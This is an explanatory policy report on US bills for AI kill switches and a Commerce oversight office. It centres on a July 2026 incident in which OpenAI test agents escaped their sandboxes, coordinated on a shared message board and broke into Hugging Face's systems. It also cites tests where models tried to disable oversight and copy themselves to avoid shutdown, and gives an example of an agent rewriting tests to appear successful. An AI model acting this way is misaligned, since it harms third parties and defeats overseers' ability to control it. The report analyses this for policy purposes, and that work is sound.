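# Proposals for a Federal AI Safety Agency and Mandatory Kill Switches for AI Agents in the United States Congress

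## AI agents, the incidents of 2026 and where Congress stands

In 2026, members of the United States Congress proposed two kinds of measures to control advanced artificial intelligence. Some bills would require AI companies to maintain a kill switch, a technical means of stopping an AI system, and would let a federal official order its use. Others would create a federal office, agency or department to supervise the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. By December 4, 2026, Congress had enacted neither kind.

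Much of the pressure on Congress came from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI confirmed its role, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

### How an AI agent is built, and what stopping one involves

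An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and credentials so that it can carry out many steps of a task without a person approving each one. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Running the model on an input, called inference, produces only text, so a model alone cannot open a file or send an email.

A separate program, often called a harness, gives the model a description of the task and a list of tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and instructions for using it. The harness carries out those instructions, adds the result to the record so far and runs the model again. This loop can repeat thousands of times, until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

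The tools can be ordinary. The environment where OpenAI tested its agents included a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software, according to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, determine what an agent can reach with its tools. An agent that holds an employee's email token can do anything with that mailbox that the employee can. Some agents can also hand parts of a job to other agents. OpenAI switches this feature on for a fraction of its training and testing, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

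These parts rarely sit on one machine. The weights may run on the developer's own servers or on servers rented from a cloud provider. The harness may run on a customer's laptop or in the customer's cloud account, and the tools act on other companies' systems. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the developer may control none of the machines involved.

A chatbot does nothing between messages, so when the user closes the window, only a record of the conversation remains. An agent may have started programs, opened accounts, scheduled jobs or passed work to other agents, and much of that continues without the model. If the developer cuts off inference, the agent takes no new steps. But a program it installed on somebody else's server keeps running until whoever controls the server removes it, and a password it copied keeps working until the issuer cancels it. Stopping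 an agent suddenly while it is moving a database or making a series of payments also leaves the job half done.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts shared AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents reached it from a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Of the two models involved, an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public, did some. A law whose duties began only when a company released a model would not have covered the research model.

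Starting on July 8, agents got out of their sandboxes and onto the public internet. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 found a shared message board that one agent had improvised, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

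The break-in ran from July 11 to July 13. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of the production machines that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. The harm to customers was much smaller than that access would have allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the customer content accessed consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Agents also misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other companies,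 and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

One possible reason the agents attacked Hugging Face is that many of them had tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they attacked mainly to find out how the scoring software worked. The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

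For lawmakers the more awkward part is who knew what, and when:

- **Late May.** A team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- **June 27.** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **July 5.** Agent traffic had crashed an internal service the night before. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and took it offline. The leaders handling this did not grasp the significance of the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.
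- **July 16.** Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion earlier that week, made it public and said that it had told law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not whose.
- **July 17.** OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face, as a customer worried about its own data.
- **July 19 and 20.** An alert about odd activity on its own network led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it matched stolen credentials in its files with those that Hugging Face had lost. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

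OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face breach nine days after they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach publicly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

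Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company also used AI to defend itself, by going through more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an intruder, so the company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

The shutdown also took more than a week, even though OpenAI was acting against its own model, largely on machines that it controlled. On July 20 OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 file repositories that they had used for messages. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down its weights. OpenAI halted all training and inference for the model and its derivatives on July 25. On July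 29 it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had turned up in the meantime.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 full transcripts. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note in the text. Because there was so much material, the team used AI tools for much of the reading, and it calls those tools often unreliable. A larger limitation is that METR looked mostly at July 7 to July 13 and did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident. The agent counts therefore have some outside support, but the only source for when OpenAI's staff noticed events is OpenAI itself, apart from what Hugging Face can confirm.

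In a September letter asking for a Senate committee on AI, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, also pointed to British government testing (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In those tests, the AI Security Institute saw frontier models act without permission in ways that involved real people and organizations. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He assumed that existing law already covers such cases, which is disputed.

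### What federal bodies can require now

Three existing bodies have a hand in this, and none of them regulates AI models as such.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has so far tested AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. A developer can decline to submit a model without breaking any CAISI rule, and CAISI cannot block the release of a model that does badly in testing.

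The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can direct federal civilian agencies to fix or disconnect their computer systems. It mostly warns and advises private companies, though it has a narrow subpoena power to identify the owners of vulnerable systems in critical infrastructure. A 2022 statute also requires it to write a rule making critical-infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents. These powers do not give CISA general authority to make an AI developer switch off a model.

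The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control arm, has the strongest powers of the three. It can require a license before a company sends listed chips, software or technology abroad, and it can put foreign firms on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them. It can also act quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that month alone Commerce issued an interim rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centers and added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. But these powers concern what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. In June 2026, Commerce's order against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raised the question of how far the department can go against a developer at home.

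### How a bill becomes a law and then a rule

A member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and it goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Both chambers must then pass the same text. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A regulatory statute often leaves the details to an agency, which publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final version that companies can challenge in court. Congress passed the incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure in March 2022, but CISA did not publish its proposed rule until April 2024. For an AI statute, a similar delay would matter most for provisions that depend on agency definitions, such as which companies the law covers. Any bill that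 has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The Congress that convenes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026. According to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, they had 56 seats in the Senate and, after a recount in Minnesota on December 3, 260 of the 435 House seats, with two Louisiana runoffs due on December 12. The new Congress convenes on January 3. Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president.

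The Democrats' House majority is large enough to pass a bill even if dozens of them vote no. In the Senate, they need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he later raised the possibility of working together on healthcare. If he vetoed an AI bill, overriding him with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if no Democrat defected, that would require about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

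The president might still sign some of the proposals. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported that in September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". But Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that he had earlier said he favored kill switches, while warning that burdensome regulation could make the United States lose the technology race. He therefore seems more likely to accept a shutdown requirement than a new regulator, though this is tentative because he has taken up and dropped positions before.

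Voters seem to care about AI. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in choosing between congressional candidates. The question combines AI and data centers, so a voter angry about a data center's electricity use counts the same as one who fears rogue agents.

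Democrats have meanwhile been arguing about who in Congress should write the law. In September, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona and then Luján asked for a Senate select committee, a panel created for a particular subject. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea in November. To press for it, he withheld his endorsement in the contest for Senate Democratic leader between Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Van Hollen backed a joint committee, with members from both chambers. Schumer's office said only that he was working closely with the incoming committee heads, according to an AP report carried by the Florida broadcaster WFTV.

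Those committee heads could lose authority over AI. A chair controls the agenda and hearings, can usually issue subpoenas and decides which bills reach a vote, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is due to chair Finance, said he would want to see the specifics. Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who expects to chair the committee on health, education and labor, did not endorse the plan either. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs Commerce until January, said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", though he also hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to succeed him. In the House, some incoming chairs have been lobbying against a select panel, which Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, declined to rule out in October.

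Luján responds to the turf problem by saying that a select committee would coordinate the existing committees without displacing any of them. That may win over the chairs, but it also removes much of the reason to create a select committee. Congress has already tried coordination. Schumer formed a bipartisan Senate working group whose 2024 report recommended at least $32 billion in spending over three years, but no major push for safeguards followed. A panel that could send its own bills to the floor would have more power, and the chairs have reason to resist it for that reason. The newest body, a cross-party House caucus on AI safety and innovation with more than two dozen members, plans to help write bills but has no formal power to advance them.

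Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on December 1, and he has not said where he stands on a joint committee. Three days later, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that the committee question was still open, along with whether a federal law should displace state laws and which competing ideas would make it into a final bill.

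## The case for a required off switch and federal shutdown orders

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is the bill before Congress that deals most directly with stopping an AI system. It would require the largest AI developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain kinds of incidents. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on July 23, 2026.

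By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, listed 12 cosponsors in late October, and only Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida are Republicans. On November 18, House Democrats elected Lieu, the bill's sponsor, as caucus chair, which makes him fourth in their leadership. He told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

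Lieu's office posted a draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), stamped July 13, ten days before he introduced it. The official U.S. House of Representatives record has the same long title, and the figures that Broadband Breakfast and PolicyRisk give for the introduced bill match the draft, so a major rewrite in those ten days is unlikely. Small changes in wording are harder to rule out, and several of the bill's problems depend on single words.

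The draft is dated July 13, when the break-in at Hugging Face was only just ending and eight days before OpenAI told the public about its role. It cannot have been written with that incident in mind, which may explain why the text fits the incident badly.

### What supporters argue

No law now requires the developer of a powerful model to keep a working way to stop it, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office with statements from five allied groups. Lieu argues that this gap matters more as AI moves from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transportation. The Hugging Face incident gives him some support, because OpenAI needed nine days to shut down every version of its own research model.

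The release also cites the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. Lieu thinks Commerce had to use an export law awkwardly because no statute gave the government a proper way to shut down models with such advanced hacking abilities. He wants "clear authority and process" instead. This argument should have some appeal even for people who distrust shutdown orders. If officials are going to act in an emergency anyway, a statute can at least specify whom they should consult and give the company a way to appeal.

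Moran says AI should keep advancing, but people must keep the ability to control it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, adds a commercial argument. He compares the bill to a car's brakes, which make it possible to drive fast, and expects developers that can monitor and stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. There is already some sign of this demand. An interviewer for TechTarget noted that some companies are adding terms resembling a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors. These contracts protect the customers who sign them, but not outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. That weakens the possible objection that the market is solving the problem without a law.

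Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sees the issue as one of national security. He cites controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. Such tests are evidence that models can behave this way in situations researchers set up, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. They are also relevant to design, because a kill switch is of little use if the model can tamper with it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, another advocacy group, supports the bill as a first step and says that addressing the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI will take more work.

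5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page that urges voters to contact Congress, also warns that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it. It cites an open letter to that effect, which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. Nat Purser, who works on U.S. policy at an institute that favors mandatory audits, similarly told AP that as models grow more powerful, it gets harder to tell why they do what they do.

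An off switch has an advantage because an engineer can stop a model without understanding it. Deciding when to stop it is harder, because several of the bill's triggers depend on what a system was hiding or what goal it was pursuing, which developers find increasingly difficult to determine.

The polling that supporters cite is limited evidence of public support. According to the release, 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, support requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The figure comes from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates government action on AI risks. The release does not give the question's wording, the poll's date or the sample size. The wording matters a lot because few people would object to a company being able to switch off its own product if the question mentioned no drawbacks.

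The 86% figure also concerns only the shutdown capability. It is not evidence that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when a company must use it, which is the more controversial half of the bill. The exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite is not evidence of this either, because it was about people's choice of candidates.

### Which companies and systems the bill covers

Under the House draft, an AI system is a "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices. The cloud price applies even if the developer trained the system more cheaply on its own chips. The draft does not specify whether "developed" means only the final training run or also the experiments and failed runs before it. Counting those earlier runs could push a system over the $100 million threshold.

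A company is a "covered entity" if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it had at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers a system purely for personal, academic or noncommercial use. An expert TechTarget interviewed thought the bill's limits should ease the concern that it would reach "the everyday deployer." That seems right for a business that builds a customer-service agent on somebody else's model. A big cloud company that resells a developer's model is a harder case. It operates the technology, offers it to others and may earn $500 million a year from it, but it could argue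 that the developer owns the model and has the shutdown duty.

The Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, must update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to reach companies whose work could advance AI capabilities relevant to national security, and how developers make their weights available. The department could therefore raise, lower or replace the dollar thresholds without going back to Congress.

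The 90-day deadline looks unrealistic given how long CISA spent on its incident-reporting rule, and the draft authorizes no money for the new work. No one would have to maintain a shutdown capability until CISA issued its rule, but the power to issue emergency orders does not depend on a rule and would apparently take effect at once. A developer could then be ordered to shut down a system before it was legally required to be able to do so.

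### What a company would have to be able to do

CISA's rule would require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more output;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The draft doesn't define shutting down, so it is hard to tell what it requires beyond stopping inference. The difference matters for an agent because the programs it installed and the jobs it scheduled can keep running without the model.

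After a covered incident, an emergency order could include suspending accounts that the Secretary had identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of any violation of the law or the company's own terms of service.

The draft bill is weaker than Lieu's press release suggests. The release says the bill requires companies to be able to throttle their systems and establishes a graduated response, but the draft only requires the Secretary to consider building the rule around graduated measures. These include slowing inference, limiting users or computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The department could consider all this and still issue a rule that contained only the four basic capabilities.

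That would be a mistake, because a hospital or power company that relies on a model would probably want a fallback to an earlier version more than anything else on the list. A developer can offer one in an emergency only if it has prepared it beforehand. The draft also doesn't require anyone to test the kill switch. CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but its deadline is 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule is due.

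Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The sponsors say reports and preserved records would let the country learn from failures. Most of that learning would happen inside the government, because under the draft, federal, state and local open-records laws would not apply to the nonpublic information companies submit.

### What counts as a covered incident

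The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify, provided that they happen outside testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The draft does not limit this to the system itself, so a disobedient engineer would count.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
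- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The draft gives four examples of loss of control. The system might disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, change its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorized access to its own weights.

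Only the trigger based on deaths and economic damage requires actual harm. The others would let the department act early, which is much of the point of a kill switch, but they also cover a good deal of ordinary misbehavior. For example, a coding agent assigned to fix a faulty program might instead rewrite the tests so that the program appears to work. The agent is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and its developer might have to report it to the government. The examples in the definition suggest that the drafters had more serious behavior in mind, but those examples follow the word "including," so they do not limit the definition.

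The main safeguard is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. That should prevent a shutdown over something as minor as rewritten software tests. However, the Secretary decides what is proportionate, and the company must comply before any court reviews that decision.

The word "goal" could also make the definition too narrow. An agent can pursue the goal its developer set by means the developer would never have allowed. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for solutions to their assigned tasks. A company in that position could argue that its agents had the intended goal and that only their method was wrong. The department could cite the examples about disobedience and altered safety restrictions in response, but a definition based on unauthorized conduct would make its case easier.

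### One order from start to finish

Suppose a covered developer's agent is working inside a payments company and switches off the log of its actions. The Secretary, acting through CISA's director, would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. Switching off the log would probably qualify as subverting a monitoring mechanism. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The draft sets no standard of proof for the determination and gives the developer no right to a hearing beforehand.

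The Secretary could then order a proportionate response. If one agent has misbehaved, that might mean suspending one customer's account. If the same thing is happening at dozens of companies, the Secretary might order the developer to stop inference for the whole model.

As soon as practicable, the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the technical record of what the system did. It would also have to notify users and operators as far as it could, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. Preserving the weights and telemetry would keep evidence for investigators and let the developer restart the model, even after a full shutdown, if the order turned out to be a mistake. But somebody could steal the preserved copy or secretly run it again. CISA would have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another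 forensic review. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a report on the incident and the order, but the draft sets no deadline for it.

A developer that appeals a shutdown order could spend a week offline waiting for a decision. If the order arrives at noon on a Monday, the developer has until noon on Wednesday to petition the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, and must keep complying in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide. If the following Monday passes without an answer, the petition fails automatically.

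The developer also has 60 days to ask the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order. The draft leaves unclear whether the developer must petition the Secretary first, and it sets no deadline for the court's ruling. Appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the draft does not remove that power. In the first week, an urgent request to the court may be the developer's only meaningful protection. The draft gives no right of petition to the payments company or any other customer whose business has stopped.

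An order also has no expiry date, and the draft contains no procedure for lifting one after the developer has fixed the fault. By then, the 48 hours for a petition will usually have passed. The department would presumably withdraw an order that had served its purpose, but a developer would still have good reason to want that in the statute.

### What it would cost to refuse

A developer that defied an emergency order would risk a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. For other violations, such as failing to maintain the shutdown capability, the maximum would be $2 million a day.

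The larger penalty, up to $20 million a day, is severe for the smallest covered company. Revenue of $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine is more than 14 times what the company would lose by shutting its system down. But the cap doesn't rise with revenue. A fine of $20 million a day is $7.3 billion a year, and a developer that earns more than that from a system would lose more revenue by complying with a full shutdown than it could owe in fines for refusing. A system that earns $36.5 billion a year brings in $100 million a day, five times the maximum fine.

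Revenue somewhat overstates the loss. A developer that stops running a model saves on computing, and some customers will move to its other models. If these offset half of the lost revenue, the break-even point would rise to $14.6 billion a year. But customers who leave for a competitor may never return, and a single day's revenue does not reflect that.

The fine also takes time to impose. The Secretary must first give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, then weigh factors such as the gravity of the violation, the company's past record and its good-faith efforts to comply. The daily amounts could add up in the meantime, but the company would not have to pay anything in the first critical days.

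For a very large developer, the threat of a lawsuit matters more than the fine. The Secretary can refer a violation that has happened, or seems about to, to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal district court. The court could issue an injunction ordering the company to comply. If the company disobeyed, it would be in contempt of court, and the judge could impose further fines without the $20 million ceiling or even jail the executives responsible. A rich company might decide that a fixed daily fine was worth paying, but it could not make the same calculation about contempt. This route could take days, because the Attorney General must bring the case and a judge must rule on it.

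A clause meant to forgive trivial violations could undercut these penalties. Under the draft, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Read literally, this covers a kill switch that fails in an emergency, so its developer could spend four weeks repairing it and owe no penalty. A court might well reject that reading because it would severely weaken the emergency power. Congress could avoid the argument by stating that the clause does not apply to emergency orders.

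### Hard cases

The Department of Homeland Security could close some of the bill's gaps by rule, because they concern which companies and systems the bill covers. One such gap involves new models, which developers release often, while the revenue test looks back to the previous calendar year. If "such technology" in the test means a particular model, a model that goes on sale in February 2027 would have no 2026 revenue and could not bring its developer under the law before January 2028. The law would miss the months when people have the least experience with the model, and a newer one may have replaced it by the time the law could apply.

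On a more sensible reading, once a developer qualifies through its older models, every system it owns that cost enough to develop could count as its covered technology, including a newly released model. The wording permits this reading but does not clearly require it. On either reading, a new company selling its first model would have no revenue from the previous year, however much it had spent on training.

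The same ambiguity affects models that a company uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. The sponsors' release suggests the same, since it describes the problem as deployed models that go rogue. Yet the definition of covered technology depends only on computing cost, not on whether a model has been released. An established developer's research model could therefore fall under the law because the company sells other models. The difference matters because an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Under either reading, the bill would not cover a laboratory that sold nothing and kept its model for its own research.

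The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop copies that run on other people's machines. If the duty to stop inference applies to every copy, the bill would in effect ban covered companies from releasing the weights of covered models, which its sponsors have not said it would do. If the duty applies only to copies that the company runs itself, the company can comply while thousands of other copies keep running. The draft requires the Secretary to consider how developers make weights available, which shows that the drafters saw the issue, but it does not resolve it. A company that only posted weights for download might also argue that it is not covered because it does not offer a hosted service or anything similar.

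The remaining gaps are more serious because only Congress could fix them. CISA can use its annual rule to change the definitions of covered entity and covered technology, but not the definition of covered incident.

The bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred. Descriptions of the bill often make the power sound broader. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a power over models that the government considers too dangerous. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. In the draft, credible risk appears only in the graduated framework that the Secretary must consider, not in the power to issue orders.

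If testers found that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the Secretary could not order a shutdown on that basis. The Secretary also could not shut down a model that criminals were using for cyberattacks until the attacks caused enough deaths or damage, or some other trigger applied. The Anthropic case, as Lieu's own release describes it, would not qualify either, since the problem there was what the models could do. The bill would give the government a clearer process than export law, but that process apparently would not cover the kind of case that led Commerce to use export law.

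A covered incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the definition of loss of control repeats the exclusion. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense on its own terms, because without it every successful test could trigger a report to the government, and developers would have a reason to test less. One of 5 Calls' examples, an authorized security test in which an Anthropic model broke into an agency's classified systems, seems to be the kind of exercise the exclusion is meant to protect.

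The Hugging Face break-in is much harder to classify. OpenAI said that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation," in a statement that Broadband Breakfast takes from Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill's wording would give some support to a developer making that argument. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing that, among other things, takes place in a controlled environment, but it attaches no such condition to "other structured testing." This implies that an exercise can still count as testing even if the developer loses control of the system being tested.

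The government's best answer is that the break-in took place on Hugging Face's production servers, and Hugging Face was not part of any test. Applying the exclusion there would not encourage careful testing, and it would protect a developer from an emergency order at the moment its test had begun to harm somebody else. The government's reading seems the better one, but a company facing the loss of its main product would have strong reason to contest it, and the Secretary would be relying on it during an emergency.

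Congress could fix the exclusion simply by limiting it to conduct that stays inside the test environment and affects only people who have agreed to take part. If Lieu gets his vote in the lame-duck session, the House has until January 3 to make that change.

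## The case for an oversight office in the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would have the government monitor the largest AI developers continuously, whereas under Ted Lieu's bill it would wait for an incident. The Commerce Department would supervise the developers, mostly through licensed private assessors, and could order a shutdown in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act.

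LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and two House committees that received the bill, the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December. Trahan's office posted the text cited here as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It is stamped July 22, so it may differ slightly from the version introduced the next day.

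### Why use Commerce and private assessors

The best argument for this approach is that private assessors could more easily hire people with the rare technical skills needed to judge whether a frontier model is safe. They could pay more than federal agencies, which struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Commerce would need to supervise only a handful of these assessors. Congress also wouldn't have to build a new agency, because Commerce already tests models and controls technology exports.

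Regular assessment should also make emergency orders better informed. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security might know little about a system until something went wrong, whereas under the FRONTIER Act an assessor would already have been inside the company for months.

The approach has some political appeal too. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and outside auditing already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. In a statement reposted by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, whose institute favors mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, though she still wanted changes.

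### Which developers the bill covers

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each performed a million billion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates.

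| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report serious incidents; obey emergency orders |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register with Commerce; report regularly on risks from internal use |
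| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | All of the above; retain a licensed assessor |

A developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up a tier. A lab that spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier, where it would not need a safety framework or an assessor. But it would still have to report serious incidents, and Commerce could order it to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover a lab with no sales.

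The compute threshold will probably become outdated, because the official in charge can raise it but not lower it. The bill requires that official to consider advances in algorithm and chip efficiency. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The law would not cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and Commerce could not lower the threshold to include it.

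### Safety frameworks and incident reports

Large developers would have to publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. It would have to cover the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the weights from theft. Developers would have to follow their frameworks or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

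"Catastrophic" has a demanding meaning here. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
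- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Companies would mostly set their own danger thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that Commerce must issue within 180 days of enactment. Companies could later loosen their thresholds, and one that made a major change would have 30 days afterwards to publish its reasons. The yearly audit would check only whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is strong enough.

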